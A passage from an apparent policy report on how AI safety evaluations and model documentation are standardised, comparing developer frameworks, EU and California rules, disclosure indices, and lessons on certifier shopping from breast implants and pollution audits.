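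The grades are already partly out of date because SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced with a very different version 3.0 in February 2026. The grades also don't measure the quality of the tests. A company could get a good grade for having a threshold even if it set the threshold far too high.

### What governments and institutes ask for

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have a safety framework and send it to the European Commission's AI Office. The chapter names four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Each developer must also define its own measurable risk tiers, and it chooses its own tests, so two signatories can use different thresholds and both comply.

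California's law similarly requires large developers to publish frameworks, and SaferAI notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. The fines make developers' promises more credible, but they also give developers a reason to promise less. A company that writes "we will stop if the model solves half of these tasks" takes a greater legal risk than one that writes "we may consider stopping".

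In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the EU code and California's law. It notes that the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The older framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the newer one sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or more than 1 billion dollars in property damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people, injured few others and did little economic damage would therefore count only under the newer definition.

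Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. If other developers do the same, the law could make their compliance documents more similar while the frameworks they use for their own decisions remain different.

Government institutes have concentrated on method. NIST AI 800-2 is American guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. It is a guide to good practice, so developers can follow it and still use different tasks and pass marks.

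The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first guidance document in July 2026. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the document complements NIST AI 800-2 and is meant for outside evaluators. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.) The guidance covers how to:

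- define an evaluation's purpose and choose suitable benchmarks
- make evaluations comparable, including the model's settings and the scoring rules
- improve elicitation through repeated attempts
- run the tests, keep logs and find faults.

Earlier in the year, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that members agreed evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and should estimate the uncertainty in their results. Members disagreed on how flexible a report template should be. They also hadn't settled how much to publish, since a detailed biological test could help an attacker.

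By late 2026, developers, institutes and regulators had reached roughly this level of agreement:

| Part | Mostly agreed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Chemical and biological weapons belong on the list | Whether to include manipulation, and how much harm counts as severe |
| Task set | The tasks should fit a stated purpose | Which tasks to use and how many to publish |
| Elicitation | A test for dangerous abilities should look for the model's best performance | How many attempts, tools and hours to allow |
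| Scoring | Evaluators should explain how they score | Who or what grades the answers |
| Threshold | Some abilities call for stronger safeguards | The wording, the baseline and any numbers |
| Action | Safeguards should grow with the danger | When to stop development, and who decides |

The frameworks also differ in which threats they list. OpenAI has a threshold for hacking and the EU code names it as a risk, but Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for it. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic manages some other risks outside this policy, so it may still address hacking, but an outsider can't compare the two companies' hacking thresholds from these documents.

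### What joint tests can show

In a joint test, several institutes hold some parts of an evaluation constant and vary others. In the network's first joint test, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, hallucinations and performance in several languages. In 2025 Singapore led a second exercise, in which members gave the same two models the same prompts translated into different languages. A third exercise, also in 2025, tested agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking.

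A joint test has to separate the effect of method from chance. Suppose two institutes each give a model one attempt at the same 50 tasks, and the model has an independent one-in-five chance of solving each. Their scores will differ by at least ten percentage points about a quarter of the time, even if they use identical methods. To tell whether a new prompt or grader made a difference, they need more tasks or repeated runs.

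Many evaluators don't report how uncertain their results are. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Changing the evaluation method can move a score much more than chance variation can. In the hacking tasks described earlier, allowing ten attempts instead of one could raise a model's score from 20 to 89 per cent.

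Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies and found no safety protocol that covers several dimensions and that developers apply consistently across frontier models. Organisations differ in the attacks they consider, the number of attempts they allow and the graders they use. Some narrower tests, such as HarmBench, have standardised parts of safety evaluation.

### Will one evaluation standard win?

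Weak network effects are one good reason to think safety evaluation won't converge on a single standard. A protocol for messages between agents is useless to a company if nobody else uses it, but a developer can learn about its own model from a hacking test that no other developer has heard of.

But comparability creates a network effect, because each developer that publishes its score on a common test can give others a reason to publish. Suppose five developers would score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a common safety test where higher is better. Buyers care about the scores, and they assume that any developer that doesn't publish has the average score of those that don't. If nobody publishes, buyers assume 70, so the developers with 90 and 80 gain by publishing. The average of the other three is 60, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The average then falls to 55, so the developer with 60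 publishes. Only the developer with 50 is left, and buyers can infer its score.

This works only if buyers trust the test and care enough about the results to change supplier. If they choose a model mainly for its price or coding ability, developers with low scores lose little by not publishing them. The strength of the network effect from comparability therefore depends on people outside the laboratories.

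Developers also prefer tests that suit them. SaferAI reports that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which xAI left out of the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft. A company can change its rules when a model would break them, though the timing doesn't prove that this is why xAI removed the thresholds.

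An agreement might still be possible because so few companies build the most capable models. The heads of three laboratories can meet in person, whereas each of the hundred toolmakers in the earlier example had to trust a long chain of reasoning about what the others would do. Developers are also learning from each other. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluator METR, finds that the 12 published policies share features such as capability thresholds.

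However, a deal between three laboratories would leave out some important competitors. SaferAI notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published frameworks nor signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, which led other companies to publish theirs. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both account for rivals with weaker protections. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. One outsider could therefore weaken a safety agreement with such exceptions by ignoring it.

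Tests also go out of date as models and threats change. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and still listed the last one as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. If a standards committee takes two years to approve a threshold, developers could have abandoned it by then.

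Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were too close to tell the models apart. Saturation at these levels affected about 43 per cent of benchmarks less than two years old and 55 per cent of those more than five years old, so writing new tests is only a limited remedy.

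Rapid change is a good argument against a fixed set of tasks, but a weaker one against a common procedure. Flu vaccines, for example, are regularly updated for new strains through a process that stays much the same. Evaluators could likewise agree on how to choose tasks, how many attempts to allow and how to report results, while replacing the tasks themselves every few months.

The argument's last premise is that nobody with enough power insists on one standard. A regulator could impose one by refusing to accept results from any other test. The European Commission has some power to move towards this, because the AI Act already calls for standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. Insurers could also insist on one standard, as American fire insurers did for electrical goods by backing Underwriters Laboratories. But insurers base prices largely on past losses, and they have no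 record of catastrophes caused by AI.

Anthropic would like outside bodies to decide which developers must make a safety case for their models and whether each case is good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence, to prevent a race to the bottom. This suggests that some developers would accept a common standard if their competitors had to follow it too.

The argument is therefore strongest for task sets and thresholds, and weakest for methods and reporting. It would suggest the argument is wrong if a regulator required every leading developer to meet the same pass mark on the same named test, or if several developers volunteered for a common test and kept publishing their scores after one of them did badly.

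Developers may also agree on the form of a safety argument before they agree on what it must prove. Anthropic's policy now calls for a "strong argument" that a risk is low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Ideally the documentation would become a safety case, an organised argument backed by evidence, as in aviation. Two companies could write safety cases with the same headings and still accept very different levels of risk.

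### Software for running evaluations

The software that runs an evaluation is a compatibility standard, even though the evaluation itself isn't. A task written for one program may not run in another, just as a game made for one console won't run on another. This creates an indirect network effect, because a program with more tasks attracts more evaluators, which gives people a reason to write more tasks for it.

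Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, an open-source evaluation program, in 2024. An evaluation in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them and a method of scoring. A British institute could write a hacking test, and a Japanese institute could run it on a different model without rewriting the test. Sharing tests this way can save governments work even if they don't agree on a pass mark.

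Evaluation frameworks show some sign of converging. METR had its own program, Vivaria, but has moved towards using Inspect. An independent evaluator gains little from maintaining its own software if it can use a shared program and spend the time on better tests. The British institute that develops Inspect doesn't sell AI models, so developers have less reason to fear that it will change Inspect to favour a competitor.

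EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness and Stanford's HELM also remain in use. The Harness is popular for running standard benchmarks on open models, and HELM compares models on many measures at once. Inspect is especially useful for agents, because it can give a model tools and a sealed-off computer to work on. These programs overlap, but a researcher who wants a quick score on a multiple-choice test has different needs from one who wants to watch an agent attack a simulated network.

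Several programs could therefore remain in use, particularly as language models make it easier to translate tasks between them. The best measure of convergence would be the share of new evaluations written for each program, with those that run in more than one counted separately. Download figures would have the same weakness as they do for MCP.

Result formats matter as much as the software. Suppose an institute shares a log of a model's answers to 200 questions, and a second institute thinks the grader was too lenient. If the second institute can read the log, it can regrade the answers without getting access to the model or rerunning the test. It could not regrade them from a final score alone.

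A common log format would also make differences in method visible. The log could record the model's version, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the grader's instructions, each in a fixed place. Two institutes could still choose different settings, but a reader could see that one allowed ten attempts and the other only one.

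## Model documentation

Few outsiders see evaluation logs, so most learn about a model's tests from the documents its developer publishes. These documents have become much longer since researchers first proposed them.

### From short cards to long reports

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which describe how a dataset was collected and what it is suitable for, much as an electronics maker describes a component. Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019, according to *MetaGAI* (2026). Later researchers proposed interactive cards and cards that software can read.

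Developers of the most capable models now mostly publish system cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns 28 recent system cards from nine laboratories into trading cards. It lists GPT-6 Astra's system card at 28,000 words, or roughly a hundred printed pages.

A card of that length can still leave out a lot. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that most system cards describe the model but not the rest of the system, such as sign-in controls, logging and limits on how many requests a customer can send. It also found that developers rarely update cards to record failures after release. OpenAI's dated notes on the Astra card are a partial exception.

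### Training compute under four sets of rules

Training compute is a good fact for comparing disclosure rules, because it is a single number and the developer knows it.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* accompanies the transparency chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The form has separate columns for the EU's AI Office, national authorities and "downstream providers", the companies that build products on a model, but none for the public. If a developer used 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the AI Office can see that figure, national authorities can see only 10²⁵, and downstream providers can see neither. The AI Office and national authorities must request the information, give a legal basis and keep it confidential.

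The national authorities' version is too coarse for most comparisons. The form doesn't specify how to round, so one developer might round 9 × 10²⁵ down to 10²⁵ while another rounds 4 × 10²⁵ up to 10²⁶, making the smaller model appear larger.

Developers also have to decide which computing to count. IBM put the cost of one of its Granite models at 10 million dollars, of which the final pre-training run took 2 million. Adding the search for good settings and the later training brings the figure to 6 million. The same choices could change a compute figure several-fold. On the EU form, developers describe the method they used, until the Commission sets a common one.

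The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It requires a public report on each new model, but the report doesn't have to include the number of operations.

The Hiroshima reporting framework comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and supports a code of conduct agreed by the G7. Its questions follow the code's 11 actions and cover an organisation's practices and policies, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Responses are therefore unlikely to show how much compute a particular model used.

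The fourth approach is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, often called an AI bill of materials. Two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, which software companies already used to list the parts of ordinary programs. SPDX 3.0 added an AI profile, a set of fields for describing models that includes the energy used in training but has no dedicated field for the number of operations. CycloneDX lets a developer put a model card inside the inventory.

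### A biological test under the same rules

The EU form has no field for safety test results. Developers report those to the AI Office under the code's separate safety chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few most advanced models.

California requires more public disclosure. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must publish these summaries by the time it releases the model, and can include them in a system card.

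The law doesn't specify whether a summary must include numbers. One developer might publish how many volunteers finished a task with and without the model, while another might write only that the model "provided some uplift", which is too vague to compare with another model's result.

Organisations that complete the Hiroshima form describe how they assess risks and vouch for their own answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The reports are public, but CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that being on the OECD's list is not an endorsement or certification. In SPDX, a developer can rate a model's safety risk as low, medium, high or serious. Software can read this rating easily, but the rating gives no information about the test.

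| Rules | Training compute | Biological test result | Who sees the answers | Can they be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU form | Two significant figures or an order of magnitude | No field | Authorities, on request | Compute roughly, by the AI Office |
| California's frontier law | Not required | Summary from large developers | The public, with redactions | Only if developers give numbers and methods |
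| Hiroshima framework | Not the focus | Description of practices | The public | Policies can, results mostly can't |
| SPDX AI profile | No dedicated field | Risk level | Whoever receives the file | Labels can, the evidence behind them can't |

### What developers fill in

Studies of ordinary model cards draw mainly on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards from the site for 11 categories of information. More than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but over 80 per cent had nothing on interpretability (how people can understand the model's decisions).

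*AdaQE-CG* (2026) measured cards field by field and found almost nothing on safety, ethics or performance metrics. Cards for language models, which made up 88 per cent of the model cards, were the least complete. The findings on metrics seem to conflict with those of *AI Transparency Atlas*, but the two studies used different samples, and a card that names a metric without giving a result might count as complete in one and nearly empty in the other. They agree more on safety, where *AI Transparency Atlas* also found significant gaps.

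Machine-readable inventories have the same gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined inventories generated for Hugging Face models. The required fields were almost always present, but information on datasets, limitations and safety was usually missing. Only 19 inventories had an entry for energy consumption, and none gave an amount or a unit. A program that checked only whether the entry existed would have counted all 19 as disclosures.

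### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The 2025 drop is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. The number of companies that prepared their own reports also fell, from 14 to seven. These companies scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled from public information, partly because companies can add facts that outsiders can't find.

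But some companies did disclose less. Seven of the nine companies in both editions lost points, including OpenAI, which fell from 49 to 35. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ operations) but not in 2025, and OpenAI named its compute provider in 2024 but not in 2025. These omissions are the clearest evidence because changes to the scoring can't explain them.

Of the 13 companies, only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used for their final training runs. Developers of the models thought to have used the most compute revealed the least about it. Four companies published risk test results at release, and only IBM gave enough detail for others to repeat the tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good score came from memorized answers.

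The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by openly describing poor safety practices. Publishing a change log earns the same single point as publishing risk results, and a company can earn some points by stating that it lacks a fact and naming the supplier that has it. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, therefore doesn't mean that its model was the safest.

### Common headings, different answers

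Developers have good reason to accept a common form, because filling in one takes less work than filling in five, and software can compare a thousand models only if it finds the same fact in the same field. They have less reason to write much under each heading, because rivals and opposing lawyers can read the answers. Google told the index's researchers that exact compute figures, combined with other details, could reveal its approach to competitors. Wan and colleagues add that copyright suits discourage disclosure of training data, and that reporting a model's risks could increase a company's liability. This suggests that developers will come to use the same form but fill it in differently.

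The 2025 index fits this prediction. Its researchers gave companies a template with example answers for the first time, and the answers became more alike. IBM copied the format of the examples almost everywhere. The template also made refusals easy to count, but it didn't produce the missing facts. Anthropic answered 27 indicators with the same sentence, which began "This information is proprietary and not disclosed publicly".

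California's law on training data, AB 2013, has been a test of the prediction since it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish a summary covering 12 categories, including the data's sources, its copyright status and whether it contains personal information. The law firm Davis+Gilbert reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published by the deadline, in varying detail. Another firm, Goodwin (2026), describes OpenAI's document as a short summary and Anthropic's as more structured. The law sets no specific penalty, and it requires only "high-level" information without defining the term (Crowell & Moring, *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, 2025).

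xAI sued to block the law. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and xAI's appeal was still pending in July, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. CAIDP, a campaign group, supports the law. The constitutional arguments could also be used against other AI transparency laws, as Sokhansanj explains in a commentary on the case, so a victory for xAI could make legislators more cautious about requiring detailed answers.

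A large platform can require developers to fill in standard fields too. Apple made app developers fill in a privacy label from December 2020. Within weeks, a Washington Post columnist found false labels, including some on apps that sent data to tracking companies while claiming to collect none. The labels had converged on one format because Apple controlled the store, but Apple relied on developers to describe their own apps.

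The EU form is a partial exception because it specifies the unit and the precision for compute, but the more precise answers are confidential. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly focus on non-public disclosure. Regulators may therefore get comparable answers, while the public gets documents that share little more than their headings.

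The prediction that forms will converge is weaker than it looks. California accepts a system card in any layout, so developers don't need a common form to comply. The AI Act requires a public summary of training data in its own template, which asks for much of the same information as California's 12 categories. Language models make it easy to copy the same facts into several forms, and *MetaGAI* and *AdaQE-CG* both study ways to generate cards automatically. Several forms could therefore last, as several protocols can when supporting a second one takes little work.

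Voluntary forms can attract many participants but still miss important ones. When the OECD launched version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework in May 2026, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and a preparatory school (OECD, 2026). The first round had produced 25 reports. Anthropic and Google had pledged to join the first round but were not on the new list, though organisations can submit reports at any time. The new version has separate questions for companies that develop models and those that only use them, which should stop readers from comparing the two groups as if they were alike.

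Business customers might push developers to disclose more. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. A company that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask questions. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

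The prediction about contents would look wrong if the leading developers began publishing their training compute, all counted the same way. Ritchie (2026) argued in December, in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, that the developers could do this almost immediately because they already know the figures.

### When a complete form is misleading

A common form improves safety assurance most when it specifies what to measure and how, and when someone can check the answers. Even without a check, a form helps readers find information and notice some omissions. But it can also make a thin disclosure look complete, especially if people judge the disclosure by how many fields are filled in.

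Suppose a form has 20 fields. One developer fills in 18 of them, including the model's name, licence and languages, but leaves out its biological test results and known limitations. Another fills in only 12, but includes the test results and limitations. The first form is 90 per cent complete and the second 60 per cent, yet the second is more useful to anyone worried about safety.

Filling in the last two fields wouldn't necessarily help, since "we tested extensively and found acceptable risk" would bring the first form to 100 per cent. CAIDP argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against a model that helps people make biological weapons, and that outsiders can't know whether a developer has done this unless it discloses its data. But a developer could fill in the relevant field with "we filter harmful content" without showing what it removed.

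Forms could reduce this problem by making developers choose between "tested, results below", "tested, results withheld" and "not tested". At present, a blank can mean either of the last two, or that the developer forgot. California's frontier law partly addresses the problem by requiring a developer that redacts its report to describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the full version for five years. Readers then know that something is missing, and an investigator could later compare the redacted report with the full version.

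## When developers can choose the standard they are judged by

The most serious of four complaints about rival safety standards is that a developer can choose the tests that make its model look good and still fill in every field of a form honestly.

### Four complaints about fragmentation

When several tests are available, a developer can choose the most lenient. The EU's code of practice leaves the choice of tests to developers, and California's law barely specifies how strict a developer's framework has to be.

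Results from different tests are also hard to compare. This matters mainly because it hides how easy some tests are. If customers could convert every score to a common scale, a developer would gain little from choosing an easy test.

Separate testing regimes can also leave dangers that none of them covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how an audit that is right about one product can still be wrong about the company. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is well protected, while the company uses a riskier model internally or keeps its model weights on poorly secured computers. But a single standard can also leave out a danger, and then nobody tests for it. Gaps are therefore a better reason for someone to keep an overall list of dangers than to have only one test.

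The last complaint is that scarce experts repeat each other's work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Running slightly different versions of old tests leaves them less time for new ones, though the repetition is worthwhile if it finds something the first test missed.

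### Twenty, thirty-six or four

Suppose two tests each miss 20 per cent of dangerous systems, and their misses are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous systems that get through | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer must pass the same test | 20% | 0.2 |
| A developer may pass either test | 36% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 |
| A developer must pass both tests | 4% | 0.2 × 0.2 |

The second test nearly doubles the number of dangerous systems that get through if developers can choose which test to take, and cuts it by four fifths if they must pass both. With five such tests, 67 per cent of dangerous systems would get through if developers could choose one, and 0.03 per cent if they had to pass all five. Real tests tend to miss some of the same systems, which would bring the two figures closer together.

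The effect of having several standards therefore depends on who chooses among them. If a regulator picks one of the two tests at random for each system, 20 per cent pass. If half of a developer's customers insist on one test and half on the other, the developer has to pass both to keep them all.

Letting developers choose between tests does reduce the number of safe systems that are wrongly blocked. Suppose each test also wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe systems. Requiring both would block 19 per cent of safe systems, while accepting either would block only 1 per cent. A developer that asks for an alternative to a faulty test may have a safe product.

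Much of the harm comes from developers being able to fail one test in private and try another. Of 100 dangerous systems, 20 pass the first test, and 16 of the other 80 pass the second. If developers had to commit to one test in advance, only 20 would get through, unless developers could predict which test their system would pass. If they could switch tests but had to publish the failure, those 16 systems would still reach customers, but customers could see that they had failed the first test.

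### Why a certifier can't be too friendly

A developer free to choose its certifier would gain nothing from one that approves everything, because nobody would believe the approval.

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this trade-off as a three-stage game. First, a product's sponsor chooses among certifiers that differ in how much they favour sponsors over users. The certifier then studies the product and decides whether to endorse it, perhaps after demanding changes to its price or design. Finally, users decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is more likely to refuse, but its approval convinces more people, so the sponsor looks for the friendliest certifier that users will still believe.

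In a simple version, a product's value to users is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +6. The average is −2, so users won't adopt the product without reassurance. A certifier that cared only about users would endorse products worth more than 0, which is 37.5 per cent of them. The sponsor does better with a certifier that endorses everything above −6. Endorsed products are then worth 0 on average, which is just enough for users to accept them, and the sponsor's chance of approval rises to 75 per cent.

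A certifier can be only so lenient, because users would stop trusting one that endorsed everything above −7. But the limit is loose enough that half of the products the sponsor's chosen certifier endorses leave users worse off.

If the product's value instead ranged from −10 to +8, users would accept a certifier that endorsed everything above −8, and the chance of approval would be 89 per cent. Lerner and Tirole likewise find that sponsors of more attractive standards choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, found a similar pattern in practice, with better standards tending to go to standards bodies that were friendlier to sponsors. An AI developer with an excellent reputation might therefore be able to choose an undemanding evaluator and still have users accept its product.

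Lerner and Tirole don't treat this as a general argument for regulation. In their model, regulators can't improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and partial regulation of an attractive standard makes society worse off. This is less reassuring for AI, because users in their model decide for themselves whether to take the risk. If someone uses an AI system to help build a weapon, its victims may never have used that system.

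### When credibility fails

Users can discount a lenient certifier's approval only if they know how lenient it is and which products have already failed elsewhere. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) studies sellers who apply first to a demanding certifier that keeps rejections secret, then to an easier one if the first rejects them.

Suppose 100 sellers have acceptable products, half of them high-quality, and nobody knows which. Fifty go straight to an easy certifier, which endorses them all. The other 50 try a demanding certifier, which endorses 25 and privately rejects 25, and the rejected sellers then go to the easy one. The easy certifier has now endorsed 75 products, of which only 25 are high-quality. Buyers can allow for this by trusting its certificate less, but they can't tell the 25 rejected products from the 50 that were never submitted to the demanding certifier.

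Credit rating agencies offered something similar before the 2008 financial crisis. Farhi and colleagues report that an issuer unhappy with a proposed rating could sometimes pay a "break-up fee", and the rating might then stay unpublished. Agencies also sold advice on how a hypothetical deal would affect a rating, so an issuer could learn the likely result before applying. In June 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed that agencies publish all their ratings.

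To stay honest, a certifier also has to care about its future profits. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) compares what a certifier can gain now by taking bribes with the profits it would lose if consumers found out and stopped trusting it. The threat of that loss is weak if the certifier puts little value on future profits, or if its mistakes take many years to come to light.

Finally, a company may want a certificate for reasons other than earning trust. If the law requires one and treats all approved certifiers alike, the company may care only about getting it cheaply and quickly.

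### The PIP breast implants

European medical device regulation had several of these problems. Before selling a higher-risk device in the EU, a manufacturer needed approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state had designated to assess such products. Most notified bodies were private. The manufacturer hired one, and its approval allowed the device to be sold throughout the EU.

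Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. Around 2000, PIP's managers began filling some implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical gel. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* describes how PIP kept the industrial gel out of its business records and falsified invoices for the medical kind. By the time French investigators uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants, and they could find out what was inside only by having the implants removed.

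TÜV's job was to assess PIP's design file and its quality system, the company's procedures for keeping its products up to standard. It assessed PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced each visit in advance, and approved the company every time. It never physically inspected an implant or audited the business records.

The rules didn't generally require it to do any of those things. According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), a notified body had to take further steps if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. But a notified body that never opened an implant was unlikely to come across such evidence.

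Courts have disagreed about whether TÜV should have caught PIP. A German appeal court thought the fraud was too advanced for TÜV to be expected to find it. A French appeal court found an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of authorised gel PIP had bought and the number of implants it had made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* says that in May 2023 France's highest court quashed all or part of several 2021 appeal judgments. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that the same court held in two 2024 rulings that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced visits or visits prompted by the facts.

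These accounts don't show that PIP chose TÜV for its leniency, so the case is not clear evidence of forum shopping. It is better evidence that a certifier can follow the rules and still miss a decade-long fraud. Competition gave certifiers little reason to go beyond the rules, because a certifier that made unannounced visits and cut open implants would have cost more, and its clients could have moved to one that didn't.

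The scandal helped bring about tougher European rules, as the Jersey Evening Post notes. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. A manufacturer can't apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment and has to disclose any earlier refusal, which makes it harder to fail in private and try again. But manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

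### An experiment on who chooses and pays

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, each plant had to hire a private auditor every year to measure its pollution and report it to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

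It still worked badly. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or roughly 850 dollars, but plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 on average. Some audit reports were said to sell for as little as 10,000. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit. Honest auditors were losing business, even though the need for credibility should have brought them more.

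For 233 of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Technical staff rechecked a random fifth of these auditors' visits. The auditors earned a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

For one air pollutant, auditors chosen by the plants reported 73 per cent of readings just below the legal limit, but independent checks found only 19 per cent in that range. Under the new system, auditors reported 39 per cent there and the checks found 14 per cent. According to the research funder 3ie, false reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. A separate part of the experiment roughly doubled government inspections, and a preliminary analysis found no significant effect on pollution.

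Because the researchers changed selection, payment and checking together, the results can't show how much payment mattered by itself. Auditors with a guaranteed fee and no rechecks might have been independent but lazy. The experiment is still unusually good evidence for the whole package, because the researchers chose at random which plants got it. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015.

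Rechecking would be harder for AI. Two competent teams measuring the same chimney a few days apart should get similar readings if the plant is running normally, but teams testing the same model for dangerous abilities may get different results because one is better at drawing them out.

### Who evaluates AI models

AI developers mostly decide who gets special access to evaluate their models. Brundage and colleagues report that in December 2025, evaluators got their money from philanthropy and the developers. Most could use a model only as an ordinary customer would, though a few, including government institutes, had seen more, such as the model's written reasoning or internal documents.

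Access to models may matter more than money. A charity can pay an evaluator's salaries, but it can't provide an unreleased model. An evaluator that wants early access has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. In Gujarat, by contrast, plants faced closure, at least officially, if they didn't submit an audit.

Developers can also influence what outsiders learn. Evaluations usually took place under confidential contracts, and developers had considerable influence over their timing, scope and publication. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Under such contracts, a developer could commission three evaluations and publish only the most favorable, although that doesn't mean any has.

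Some secrecy is useful because private testing before release gives a developer time to fix what the testers find, as OpenAI did with the weaknesses Britain's AI Security Institute found in GPT-5. If every early failure became public at once, developers might invite fewer tests. One compromise would be a public register, with much the same purpose as clinical trial registers, that lists each evaluation when it begins and summarizes the result once the model is released.

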